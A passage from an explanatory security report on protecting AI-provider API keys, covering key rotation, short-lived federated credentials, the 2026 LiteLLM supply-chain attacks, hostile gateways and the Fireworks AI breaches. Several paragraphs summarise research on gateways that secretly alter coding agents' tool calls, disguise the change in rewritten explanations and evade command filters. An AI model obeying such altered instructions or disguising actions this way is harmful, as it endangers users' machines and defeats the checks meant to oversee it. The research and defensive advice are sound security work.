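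Old backups can be dangerous because they may contain keys that nobody has revoked. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes an intruder who entered a company's systems in late 2025 with AWS keys that investigators suspect first leaked in 2022, in a breach at a password-management company. Copies of a revoked key in backups, old code and chat messages are harmless in themselves, but restoring an old backup can put the revoked key back into a live application and cause an outage.

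### How much a 90-day schedule helps

Suppose a deployer rotates a key every 90 days, and a thief is equally likely to steal it at any moment in that period. If nobody notices the theft, the key stays valid for between zero and 90 more days, or 45 on average. Thieves have tested keys within half an hour, and in the Wiz case, heavy use began about four days after the first test. The table applies the same calculation to different rotation schedules and compares the results with these two delays.

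| Rotation interval | Average remaining life of a stolen key | Chance it ends within 30 minutes | Chance it ends within 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 0.02% | 4% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 0.07% | 13% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 0.3% | 57% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 2% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 50% | 100% |

Rotating keys every 90 days almost never stops a thief before the first test, and it would rarely stop one who waits four days. Even in the METR case, where the misuse lasted three weeks, the chance of a rotation during that time would have been only 23%. To protect against active thieves, a deployer has to replace credentials daily or hourly, which people cannot reliably do by hand.

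Scheduled rotation helps much more with old leaks. It would have disabled a key from 2022 long before anyone tried it in 2025. It also gives a team practice, since people who have recently replaced a key know where the application reads it. But every rotation can cause an outage and requires a person or program to handle a new secret. A thief still inside the deployer's systems can copy the new key.

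The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has guidance on related kinds of secret. Its 2020 key-management guideline, SP 800-57, suggests using a symmetric authentication key, a cryptographic key that two parties share, for no more than about two years. Its 2025 password rules tell services not to force periodic changes, but to require a change after evidence of compromise. One reason not to force periodic changes is that people who must keep changing passwords tend to choose weak ones, but this does not apply to API keys, which software generates at random. Neither document justifies an interval of exactly 90 days, so a deployer might do better to base the interval on how long it could tolerate an unnoticed theft.

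### Short-lived credentials

Workload identity federation removes the need for a permanent key. It lets a workload, or running program, prove its identity through an identity provider, a system the deployer already uses that issues signed statements of identity called identity tokens. For example, if a shop's support assistant runs on Google Cloud, the platform can identify the program and give it a token.

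Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains the setup. An administrator first registers the identity provider with Anthropic, then creates a service account, and finally writes a rule that connects them. The rule might allow identity tokens from this Google Cloud issuer, for this particular program, to act as the support assistant's service account. The program then gets access as follows:

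1. Google Cloud gives the program an identity token, which names the issuer and the program and soon expires.
2. Anthropic's client library sends the identity token to Anthropic, together with the number of the rule.
3. Anthropic checks the signature using the identity provider's public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. It also compares the token's contents with the rule.
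4. If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access token for the service account.
5. The library sends the access token with each model request and repeats the exchange shortly before the token expires.

An Anthropic access token lasts an hour by default, and the rule can set a lifetime from one minute to 24 hours. The token normally cannot last longer than twice the remaining life of the identity token, so if the identity token has ten minutes left, the limit is 20 minutes. By contrast, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, OpenAI's access tokens last at most an hour and never outlive the identity token.

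A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average, compared with 45 days for a key rotated every 90 days. If the thief sells the token or queues it for later use, it will no longer work by then. However, an intruder who remains inside the program can still request new tokens.

The rule must also be narrow. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* gives an example in which one condition accepts identity tokens from any branch (a separate line of changes) of a code repository, and a second condition restricts this to the main branch. Without the second condition, anyone able to run an automated job on a test branch could get the same access as the live application.

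Anthropic's library uses an API key before it tries federation, so if a team switches to federation but leaves an old key in the program's settings, the key silently takes priority. The application works normally, so the team may believe that it no longer uses a permanent key. Anthropic tells customers to set up federation alongside the old key, remove the key from every place that supplies it, check which credential the program is using, and then delete the key.

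OpenAI also accepts digital certificates instead of identity tokens, but it does not check whether the issuer has revoked a certificate. If a thief copies a certificate's private key, the deployer has to block the certificate in its OpenAI settings as well as having the issuer revoke it. Anthropic can issue one-hour tokens to genuine copies of an iPhone or Mac app, so the developer doesn't have to put a key inside the app.

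### When an intruder abuses the trust

Federation replaces trust in a stored key with trust in the identity provider. Anthropic warns that a long-lived secret one step earlier in the authentication chain can defeat federation. Google Cloud describes a similar case, a 2025 breach involving OpenID Connect, the standard behind most of these identity tokens.

In August 2025, an unknown group put credential-stealing code into Nx, a popular software package. At one victim company, a developer's code editor updated its Nx plugin and ran the code, which stole the developer's GitHub access token. Two days later, a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 began searching the company's GitHub account and found credentials for a service account. The company let automated jobs on GitHub deploy software to AWS through OpenID Connect, without storing AWS keys.

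On the third day, UNC6426 used the service account to get temporary AWS tokens for the role that deployed software. This role could create other roles, so the group created one with full administrator rights. The group went from a stolen GitHub token to control of the AWS account in less than 72 hours. It copied stored files, shut down live servers and databases, and made the company's private code public. The company detected the activity three days after the first compromise and removed the intruder.

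The AWS tokens were short-lived, but this did not help, because the group could request more and soon had a role of its own. A permanent AWS key with the same permissions would have been no safer, and would have kept working until someone revoked it. The more serious fault was that the deployment role had too many permissions. Google Cloud recommends allowing such a role to update existing systems but not to create new roles, and using short-lived GitHub tokens limited to specific repositories. It also recommends an immediate alert when an automated account creates an administrator.

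An intruder with only an OpenAI access token could not repeat the last step, because these tokens do not work with OpenAI's administrative interface. The intruder could still run up a bill and use any data the service account can read.

### Automatic revocation

A provider can sometimes find a publicly leaked key before the deployer does. In a secret-scanning partnership, the provider tells a code-hosting site such as GitHub what its keys look like. The site searches public code for matching strings and reports them to the provider, which can check each key, revoke it and notify the owner without the deployer having to act first.

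Google says it acts quickly when its systems detect a leak of one of its newer Gemini keys. Google Cloud also disables exposed service-account keys by default. This kind of enforcement was harder with Google's older keys because, as Leon points out, Google used the same format for public identifiers and for keys that gave access to private data. A scanner that found such a key on a web page could not identify it as a leak from its format alone.

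Automatic revocation has to be very fast, because a thief may try a published key within ten minutes, as happened in Entro's test. Scanners of public code also miss keys that thieves take from private repositories, chat messages or a running server. If a provider revokes a live key without warning, it causes the same outage as an emergency rotation, at a time the deployer did not choose. For most deployers, that outage is still better than leaving an exposed key active.

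A deployer can also automate revocation. Google's *API Key Management and Security* is a practical exercise that includes deleting a key after abnormal use. This covers thefts that no public scanner would detect, but a surge in use after a successful product launch can also trigger the deletion. Reversibly disabling the key instead would make a false alarm less disruptive.

### Why leaked keys keep working

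GitGuardian tested leaked secrets from 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked. When it retested them a year later, in January 2026, just over 64% did. At that rate, about six percentage points a year, the rest would take more than a decade to stop working.

Newer leaks follow a similar pattern. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 77% of secrets leaked in 2025 still worked, as did 70% of those from 2024 and 66% of those from 2023. Most owners who revoke a leaked secret seem to do it fairly soon, while the others mostly leave it active. The figures cover only secrets that GitGuardian could test, and they include many kinds besides keys for AI services.

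GitGuardian says teams don't rotate secrets because they fear an outage. The company sells tools for managing secrets, so it has an interest in describing the problem this way, but the fear is reasonable. If nobody knows which programs use an old key, revoking it is the only sure way to find out, and whoever revokes it may be blamed for what breaks. The risk of leaving the key alone is less visible, because a theft may never happen, or may happen years later under a different manager.

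By default, an API key works until someone revokes it, but a key with an expiry date stops working on that date. OpenAI and Anthropic both let an organization's administrators set a maximum lifetime for keys. OpenAI says its limit applies to new keys, so a deployer that turns it on still has to find its old keys and revoke them one by one.

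## Malicious code in client libraries, gateways and plugins

Replacing a stolen key does not restore security while malicious code can read the new one. Such code may arrive in a library update or run on a gateway or plugin that another company operates. In 2026, attackers twice put malicious code into the LiteLLM gateway.

### How one package can expose every key

A library that works with many providers has to attach the right key to each request, so the keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and any others end up in one process (a single running program). All the code in a process can normally read the same memory, files and settings, so even a package that only formats dates could read the keys. Most applications load dozens of packages, many of which the deployer never chose and which were installed only because other packages depend on them.

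A package can also differ from its public source code. Developers usually edit the code on a site such as GitHub, and an automated build pipeline then tests it, packages it and uploads the file to PyPI. Users' machines download the package from PyPI rather than GitHub. Anyone with the project's upload credential can skip the pipeline and publish a file built from different code, and a deployer who reviews the public code will find nothing wrong.

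Attackers also target libraries that serve a single provider. In May 2026 they published a malicious version of mistralai, Mistral AI's Python client library. The same campaign hit more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript package repository. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral without using mistralai. Deployers can likewise reduce their risk by using fewer packages.

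### March 2026: stolen publishing credentials

The first attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner that the project ran in its build pipeline. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking it against a known checksum. A hacking group called TeamPCP had published a malicious version, and when the pipeline ran it, the group apparently obtained the project's credential for publishing on PyPI.

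On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. The code on GitHub stayed clean, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only when a program loaded the part of LiteLLM that contained it. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that Python runs automatically whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough for the malicious code to run the next time Python started (Willison, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, 2026).

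The code searched each machine for API keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. The official advisory, reproduced in Schaumann (2026), *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, adds that the malware requested the machine's temporary credentials from cloud platforms and tried to read AWS Secrets Manager. Keeping keys in a secrets manager therefore did not protect them if the infected machine had permission to fetch them. The malware also installed a program that contacted the attackers for further instructions, so removing LiteLLM did not clean the machine.

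The attack was discovered quickly because a mistake in the malware crashed a computer. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post by Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing library, suggests that the attack could otherwise have gone unnoticed for days or weeks. The attackers also tried to slow the response. *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (Proulx, 2026) reports that they used a maintainer's hijacked GitHub account to silence the public warning and expose 70 of the company's private repositories.

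Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available to install. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, though it told anyone who had installed the package within a window of more than five hours to check their systems. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives at least two hours. A Google investigation found a window of more than six hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026). A deployer searching its records should use the longest of these windows, since checking a few more hours takes little extra work.

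According to Sonatype, LiteLLM is downloaded three million times a day. At that rate, there would be about 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 750,000 in six hours, though many users would have been downloading older versions.

Estimates of who lost credentials came months later. The security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 stolen files. It identified 118,829 of them as data from build machines and linked these to 2,488 business domains. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. The pipeline figure is almost the same as the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive, so CloudSEK may have counted every file as a pipeline. The two companies roughly agree on the number of organisations, which is probably the better guide to the scale of the attack. eSecurity Planet reported a third estimate,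 of 195 terabytes of stolen material, which is more than a thousand times the size of Hudson Rock's archive.

The attack did not affect people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a package containing the program and everything it needs, because the image used fixed versions of its components and did not fetch the malicious release. LiteLLM stopped publishing for a week, brought in Mandiant and rebuilt its pipeline. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists the changes, including separate repositories for testing and release, signed Docker images and an end to permanent PyPI credentials.

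### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

On 27 May 2026, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. It contained the master key to an experimental internal tool that let AI agents propose code changes. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (LiteLLM, 2026), the team soon noticed the mistake, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. Overwriting the file also did not erase the old version, because GitHub can keep old versions available at their direct addresses. LiteLLM's account of the attack links to the old version.

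On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an intruder used the master key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token was unrestricted, so it gave control of every repository, and GitHub did not require a second login step. The intruder then ran automated jobs that copied out more secrets, including two engineers' tokens, and searched LiteLLM's other systems mainly for model providers' API keys.

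LiteLLM had designed its release process so that one stolen account could not publish a package. Normally an engineer started each release, and an account tied to a physical device in the office approved it. Earlier that week the team had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any engineer could approve a release started by another. On 21 October the intruder used the owner's token to turn off protections on the release repository and pointed it at a malicious copy of the code. The intruder then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM says the owner's token could have removed the approval rule anyway, and thinks the intruder used separate accounts to attract less attention.

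The malicious LiteLLM version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 and stopped the PyPI downloads at 13:23. The malicious Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the team first had to wake the people who could remove them. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that several general Docker labels, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to them during this time. A server set to fetch "latest" could have received the malware without anyone deciding to upgrade.

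As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that it also installed a backdoor. KIberblick adds that it took browser passwords, cloud credentials and the provider keys stored in the gateway's database.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM release. The number of users is probably much lower, as with LiteLLM's other download counts. About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker began testing stolen AWS credentials to see which models they could use. PyPI had removed the package nearly three hours earlier, but this did not protect deployers that had already installed it. By 26 October, no organisation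 had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

Routine key rotation would have prevented this attack. On a 90-day schedule, LiteLLM would have replaced the master key by 25 August at the latest, more than six weeks before the intruder used it.

### Gateways that alter or copy traffic

A hostile gateway receives every request the deployer sends, so its operator does not need to put malware on the deployer's machines. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for hostile gateways among 28 paid ones sold through online shops and 400 free ones shared in public communities.

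Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes how the researchers tested the gateways. They opened an account at each gateway and sent it traffic from a coding agent, an AI program that edits files and runs commands. They ran every returned command on an isolated test machine and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They also sent decoy AWS credentials through each gateway and waited to see whether anyone used them. They called a gateway malicious only if it had replaced a command or software package with one that an attacker controlled.

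One paid gateway and eight free ones altered commands. In another 17 cases, all at free gateways, a decoy AWS credential was later used, and one free gateway emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50. Two of the eight free gateways that altered commands concealed the behavior. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other acted only when an agent was running commands without human approval on Rust or Go projects.

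These figures describe a cheap, mostly Chinese-language market, not established commercial gateways. One hostile gateway among the 28 paid ones is too few to show whether paying makes a customer safer. The sample could contain more hostile gateways than the study found, because an operator can copy secrets without using them during the study, and the study may have missed other triggers.

Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 responses from their 20 services, but the two results are compatible because they chose services that accepted ordinary card or PayPal payments and sent fixed, standalone requests, without the credentials and long agent sessions that might have attracted an attack. Four services did return tool calls after the request had explicitly disabled them, though none did so in the second round. An application should therefore enforce its own limits on tools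 and not assume the gateway will pass them on.

Even an honest gateway may send requests through others that the customer does not know about. A reseller might buy access from another reseller, who uses a commercial gateway. To study this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected gateways as decoys and waited for strangers to find them. Other people's traffic soon passed through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a hostile operator could have changed what it did without an elaborate disguise.

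The researchers also leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums that gateway operators use. People ran 100 million tokens through it, including more than seven coding sessions. The traffic could have come from gateway operators or from unrelated thieves, and OpenAI's records alone were not always enough to tell them apart. In either case, a developer could have been using a stolen key while believing the service was ordinary, and the key's owner might have been able to see the text.

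A deployer that runs its own gateway doesn't rely on an outside operator, but faults in the gateway software can still expose keys, even without a malicious release. Crosley describes a LiteLLM flaw that let any logged-in user make the gateway send its provider keys to an address the user chose. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that a feature for checking messages could write API keys to logs, where anyone with log access could read them.

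### What coding agents do with an altered answer

A customer can easily overlook an altered answer because a tool call stays valid when someone changes a command inside it. Liu and colleagues tested this with four coding agents, and in at least 99.6% of cases the altered call reached the agent in a form it could accept. A permission prompt might still have stopped the call from running.

In July 2026, Fu and colleagues placed their own gateway between the model and Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or OpenCode, and tested 400 handmade malicious changes. Some replaced the model's answer, while others left it intact and added an action. In the subtler versions, the gateway also rewrote the explanation to match the harmful action, or generated a new answer that read as if the model had intended the action. Without additional protection, all four agents had a defence success rate of 0% at every level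 of subtlety.

This result shows what a hostile gateway can do but not how often such attacks happen, because the researchers wrote the malicious changes themselves and assumed complete control of the gateway. The possible harm depends on what the agent can access. A coding agent on a developer's laptop may be able to install software, read private files or change code that later goes to customers. The shop's support assistant can do much less harm if it can only look up parcels.

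Fu and colleagues also tried a list of permitted commands and a second model that reviewed each response. Both reduced the danger in some settings, but neither fully prevented the attack. In Liu and colleagues' tests on artificial examples, a filter that allowed only approved download sites and packages blocked every malicious command and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. But it failed every time the attacker knew about it and used an approved site. Software that flagged unusual commands caught 89% of the simple attacks but only about half of the disguised ones, and raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless commands.

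These checks cannot compare the response that arrives with the one the provider sent. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that providers sign each response, including the model's name and any tool calls. The application could then verify the signature and reject a response that someone had changed on the way. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that offered this for tool calls. Signing responses would not protect secrets in the request, because the gateway reads the request before passing it to the provider.

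### Running the gateway in attested hardware

The sealed gateway that Xie and colleagues built, called AEGIS, tries to protect both requests and responses without changes by the provider. Even the machine's administrator cannot see into its sealed area, called an enclave. A request travels through it as follows:

1. The enclave loads the forwarding code, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of exactly that code.
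2. The hardware signs a statement with the fingerprint and the enclave's public encryption key. This process is called attestation.
3. A small program on the client's machine checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an audited version.
4. If they match, the client sends the request in a form that only the enclave can decrypt.
5. The enclave forwards the text unchanged to a provider address fixed in its code, then returns the answer through the same protected connection.

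This adds about six milliseconds per request, which few users would notice when an answer takes seconds. A matching fingerprint proves only which code is running, so someone still has to check that the code is harmless. The code that handles the text is 851 lines long, short enough for a person to read. When the researchers planted ten faults to test whether coding agents could help with an audit, one agent found eight and another found all ten.

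The design blocked all four types of attack that Liu and colleagues described. The operator can still see message sizes, timing and token counts, which may reveal something about the messages' content. The operator can also refuse requests and choose which provider account to use.

The provider's API key remains exposed as well. The ordinary part of the machine, outside the enclave, handles accounts and billing and passes the key to the enclave for each request. An attacker who breaks into that part could steal the key without reading any customer's text. The design also does not cover physical attacks on the hardware or leaks through its timing or power use. Malware on the client's own machine, like that in the LiteLLM packages, could read the text before the client encrypts it.

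### Plugins and the access they receive

A plugin receives less of a conversation than a gateway does, but it often holds credentials for email, documents or code. It may also run as an ordinary program on the user's computer, with access to the same files as the user.

In March 2024 the security company Salt Security described several flaws in early ChatGPT plugins. ChatGPT did not properly check who had begun a plugin installation, so an attacker could trick someone into installing a plugin connected to the attacker's account. That plugin might then receive the victim's messages. PluginLab, a service for building plugins, issued login codes without confirming the user's identity, so an attacker could have entered another person's account on AskTheCode, a plugin with access to GitHub, and reached that person's private code. Some plugins would also send a login code to an address that an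 attacker supplied. The companies fixed the flaws, and Salt reported no evidence of real attacks. OpenAI closed that plugin system in April 2024.

Malicious code can also be added to a plugin after it has been approved. In September 2025, Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an npm package that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. Its author had no connection with Postmark and had copied the company's code. Fifteen versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the author. People were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week, and the emails could have included password resets, invoices and internal messages.

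The package needed no new permission to forward mail, because users had already allowed it to send email. Their assistants still reported, correctly, that messages had been sent. The author later removed the package from npm, but installed copies would have kept forwarding mail until users deleted them.

Attackers can also steal the access tokens that connect a plugin or integration to other services. In August 2025, an intruder stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat product that companies use on their sales websites. Over about ten days, the intruder used them to copy data from Salesforce, where many of those companies store customer records, and searched it for AWS keys and other credentials. Google's researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The requests appeared to Salesforce to come from an integration that each customer had approved. Changing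 employees' passwords would not have stopped them, because the tokens worked without those passwords.

Gateways increasingly manage plugins too, which gives intruders another way in. In April 2026, OX Security reported that Anthropic's software library for MCP would run any command it was given as a plugin. In older versions of LiteLLM, anyone with a valid gateway key could access this feature, even if the key was meant only for calling a model. LiteLLM now restricts it to administrators.

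### How common defences would have performed

The table compares five defences against the two LiteLLM attacks, the gateways in Liu and colleagues' survey, and postmark-mcp.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Hostile gateway | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version with a hash | Works unless the deployer upgraded that day | Works unless the deployer upgraded that day | No effect | Works until the next upgrade |
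| Waiting a week to update | Works | Works | No effect | Borderline |
| Signed build record | Works if users require one | Signature would be valid | No effect | No effect |
| Least privilege | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss | Little effect |
| Separate process for keys | Protects applications, not the gateway | Protects applications, not the gateway | No effect | Protects model keys, not email |

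A deployer can pin a package to one exact version and record its hash (checksum), so that the installer refuses any other file. This would have kept existing systems on a clean LiteLLM release in both attacks. Pinning a clean Trivy version the same way would also have protected LiteLLM's own pipeline from the malicious Trivy release.

Deployers should also pin Docker images by digest, which is a hash of the image's contents, because a label such as "latest" can move to a different image. Pins must also cover the packages that other packages bring in. However, pinning does not detect malware. A deployer that upgraded to LiteLLM 1.107.0 and pinned its hash would have installed the same malicious file every time.

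A deployer can delay updates by setting its installer to ignore any release less than, say, seven days old. This would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, which were available only for hours. It would have helped less with postmark-mcp, because about a week passed between the hostile version and Koi's report. Delaying also relies on someone else finding the problem. If everyone waited, fewer crashes would reveal bad releases, though security companies scan new packages without waiting for customers to install them.

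Delaying updates leaves known vulnerabilities open for longer. LiteLLM warns that attackers can use a published fix to work out how to exploit the original flaw, and AI agents make this faster. In October 2026, LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry that gives organisations the most serious fixes before the public release. For the flaw that exposed provider keys, LiteLLM published the first fixes on 9 August and described the problem on 26 August. A deployer who waited a week to install those fixes would still have had them ten days before the description appeared, but deployers cannot count on such a gap. It is sensible to let someone approve urgent security updates early after checking what changed.

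Build provenance is a signed record of which pipeline built a package and from what source. In March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, so they could not have produced a valid record for their files. This would have helped users only if their installers had required one. After the attack, LiteLLM planned to add such records.

In October the intruder controlled the pipeline itself, and LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A valid signature would therefore have given users false confidence. A record naming the source repository might have revealed the malicious copy if the user's software had checked it against the expected repository. Comparing the package with LiteLLM's public code would probably have revealed the difference in both attacks, but few deployers do this for every update.

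Since November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without storing a permanent signing key, so there is no such key to steal. An intruder who can trigger a release may still obtain a valid signature. A build record for postmark-mcp would have correctly shown that the package came from its author, who was the attacker.

Least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs, reduces what a thief can take, though it does not keep malware out. If LiteLLM's agent tool had held a token for only a few repositories, the intruder would not have gained control of all the repositories at once. AWS credentials without permission to use Bedrock would have been useless for the model tests that followed the October release.

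To limit the damage from a hostile gateway, a deployer can keep passwords and private files out of prompts and require approval before the agent runs commands. Plugins are harder to restrict. For example, postmark-mcp needed permission to send email, which also let it send hidden copies. Limiting it to approved recipients would have stopped the copies, but only if a separate system enforced the limit.

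A deployer can keep provider keys in a small separate program, preferably on another machine, that adds them to requests. The application never sees the keys, so malware in one of its packages cannot read them from memory. The malware could still send requests through the program, but it could not copy the keys for use elsewhere.

A gateway can serve this purpose unless the malicious code is in the gateway itself. The separate program should therefore be as simple as possible, use few outside packages, and be able to connect only to the providers it needs. Both LiteLLM attacks sent stolen data to web addresses unrelated to model calls, so a strict limit on outgoing connections would have blocked those transfers.

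Short-lived credentials would also have helped in October. The first known tests of the stolen credentials came nearly two hours after LiteLLM had removed the last malicious images, so a one-hour token copied before the removal would already have expired. Short expiry times would not have helped on machines where the backdoor was still running.

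## Breaches at model providers and at companies that store customers' keys

A deployer can control which packages it installs but cannot inspect a supplier's servers. If an intruder copies keys or prompts from those servers, the deployer has to wait for the supplier to notice the theft, work out what the intruder took and report it. In autumn 2026, customers of the model provider Fireworks AI waited weeks for a full account, and each notice described a larger theft than the last.

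### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs and trains open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It has over 10,000 customers, including Cursor, a coding company, and Notion, which makes software for shared documents, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. David (2026) explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the intruder had read environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) from customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Some of these variables contained API keys and tokens. In its first notice, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or live requests.

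Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and published a longer notice on 9 November. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the intruder had also taken account and billing information and, from some customers, datasets and unfinished model weights. The notice also disclosed another intrusion, which began on 23 October with an attack on a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day the intruder went through that company to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran a program there, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report Claims Journal carried, that this breach involved tens of thousands of files.

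A third notice, on 17 November, changed the dates. According to 日本時事新聞's *Notion AIのチャット記録、委託先Fireworks AIへの不正アクセスで流出 認証情報の変更求める* (2026), a Japanese news report, the first intrusion lasted from 3 August to 7 October. The intruder used stolen Fireworks credentials and a flaw in one of the company's services. The second ran from 23 to 30 October and reached part of the live system. It exposed the account and billing details of every account created before 30 October, including addresses, payment history and balances. Fireworks says it does not store card numbers.

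These corrections affected what customers needed to do. A customer who read the first notice and searched its usage records from 6 October would have missed two months of possible misuse. The end date moved as well. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that Fireworks said in its 9 November notice that it had seen no successful access to its customer-facing systems since 25 October. The two notices may be compatible if the intruder stayed in internal systems for the last few days. Even so, a customer who had stored a new key at Fireworks on 26 October, believing the danger over, would have been wise to replace it again.

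Fireworks linked the first intrusion to a criminal group that resells stolen access to language models, and reported it to the police. It did not say on 9 November who was behind the other intrusion.

### Notion's chats

Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product. It also sent stored conversations from its assistant, Notion AI, to Fireworks, which sorted them into categories for a feature called Insights. Insights showed administrators how their staff used AI. The table follows the timeline that Notion (2026) published.

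| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November, evening | Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which proved to be synthetic test data |
| 3 November, morning | Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deleted all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks warned that intruders might have accessed customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirmed the final set of affected data |
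| 9 November | Notion contacted affected customers |

Synthetic data is text made up for testing, so Notion had no reason to alarm its customers after the first notice. It still cut the connection within hours. If it had waited for evidence that the theft involved real customers, it might have kept sending conversations to Fireworks for another three days.

Fireworks gave Notion the affected data on 8 November, four days after Notion had deleted all its data from Fireworks. Fireworks presumably had a copy from its investigation. Without that copy, Notion could not have told its customers which conversations the intruder had taken.

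Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas that companies or teams use, were affected. The transcripts contained everything the users had typed and all the assistant's answers, including passages quoted from the users' documents. They might also include text that a user had selected on an open page. They did not include attached spreadsheets or images, 日本時事新聞 reports.

Notion called most of the transcripts "unattributable", meaning that they carried no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that this offers only partial protection. A missing label does not help a user whose conversation contains a customer's name, a draft contract or a password.

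### The API keys inside the chats

Gonzales (2026) reported in *Notion Breach Fallout* on 17 November that the breach had exposed other companies' API keys. The keys were in the text of the conversations, rather than in a store of keys that Notion kept at Fireworks, because people had pasted them into the assistant.

On 9 November, Notion told affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted. On 11 November it revoked the keys it had issued itself, which were the only ones it could revoke. The next day it reported the rest to the companies that had issued them.

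Even if a customer acted the same day, a thief had already had at least ten days to use a pasted key, because both intrusions had ended by 30 October. In the cases Wiz studied, someone tested the stolen keys within half an hour.

The warning also didn't always reach the person who had pasted the key. Cornelißen cites users on the forum Hacker News who said Notion had not told ordinary members automatically, which left the workspace owner to pass the message on. Owners could download a list of affected members with the number of entries for each, and some could also get a copy of the text in which Notion had marked likely credentials.

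### Keys that Uber and Cursor had given to Fireworks

Some customers had given Fireworks credentials for their own storage, and Uber had set up a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October. On 7 October an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data in Uber's environment, and Uber's alerts did not go off, according to David. Fireworks notified Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection that day. An immediate warning to every customer on 6 October might have prevented this theft.

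Cursor's loss began with a key that could only read files. Fireworks used it to fetch records of coding sessions from a shared storage area. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes what happened after an intruder obtained the key:

1. The intruder copied the session records, most of which dated from 2025. Cursor normally removed credentials from such records, but a few remained.
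2. The intruder used these credentials to enter some of Cursor's business tools, and copied old source code, support emails and further credentials.
3. On 29 October the intruder used a stolen credential to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into Cursor's extension store.

The malicious extension was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users could have received it. Fewer than 0.05% of users had session records exposed, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. Those few credentials were enough for the intruder, who started with read access to old files, to put malicious software on other people's computers.

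Cursor's own monitoring had detected the activity. The company then disabled the key it had given to Fireworks, moved its model requests elsewhere and replaced the credentials across its internal systems. It sent administrators a list of the keys to replace and asked the issuing companies to revoke them. Cursor has since restricted where more of its credentials can be used, though this would not stop a thief inside a supplier's network.

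Uber, Cursor and Notion trace their incidents to Fireworks. David notes that none of the public statements confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

### What zero data retention covers

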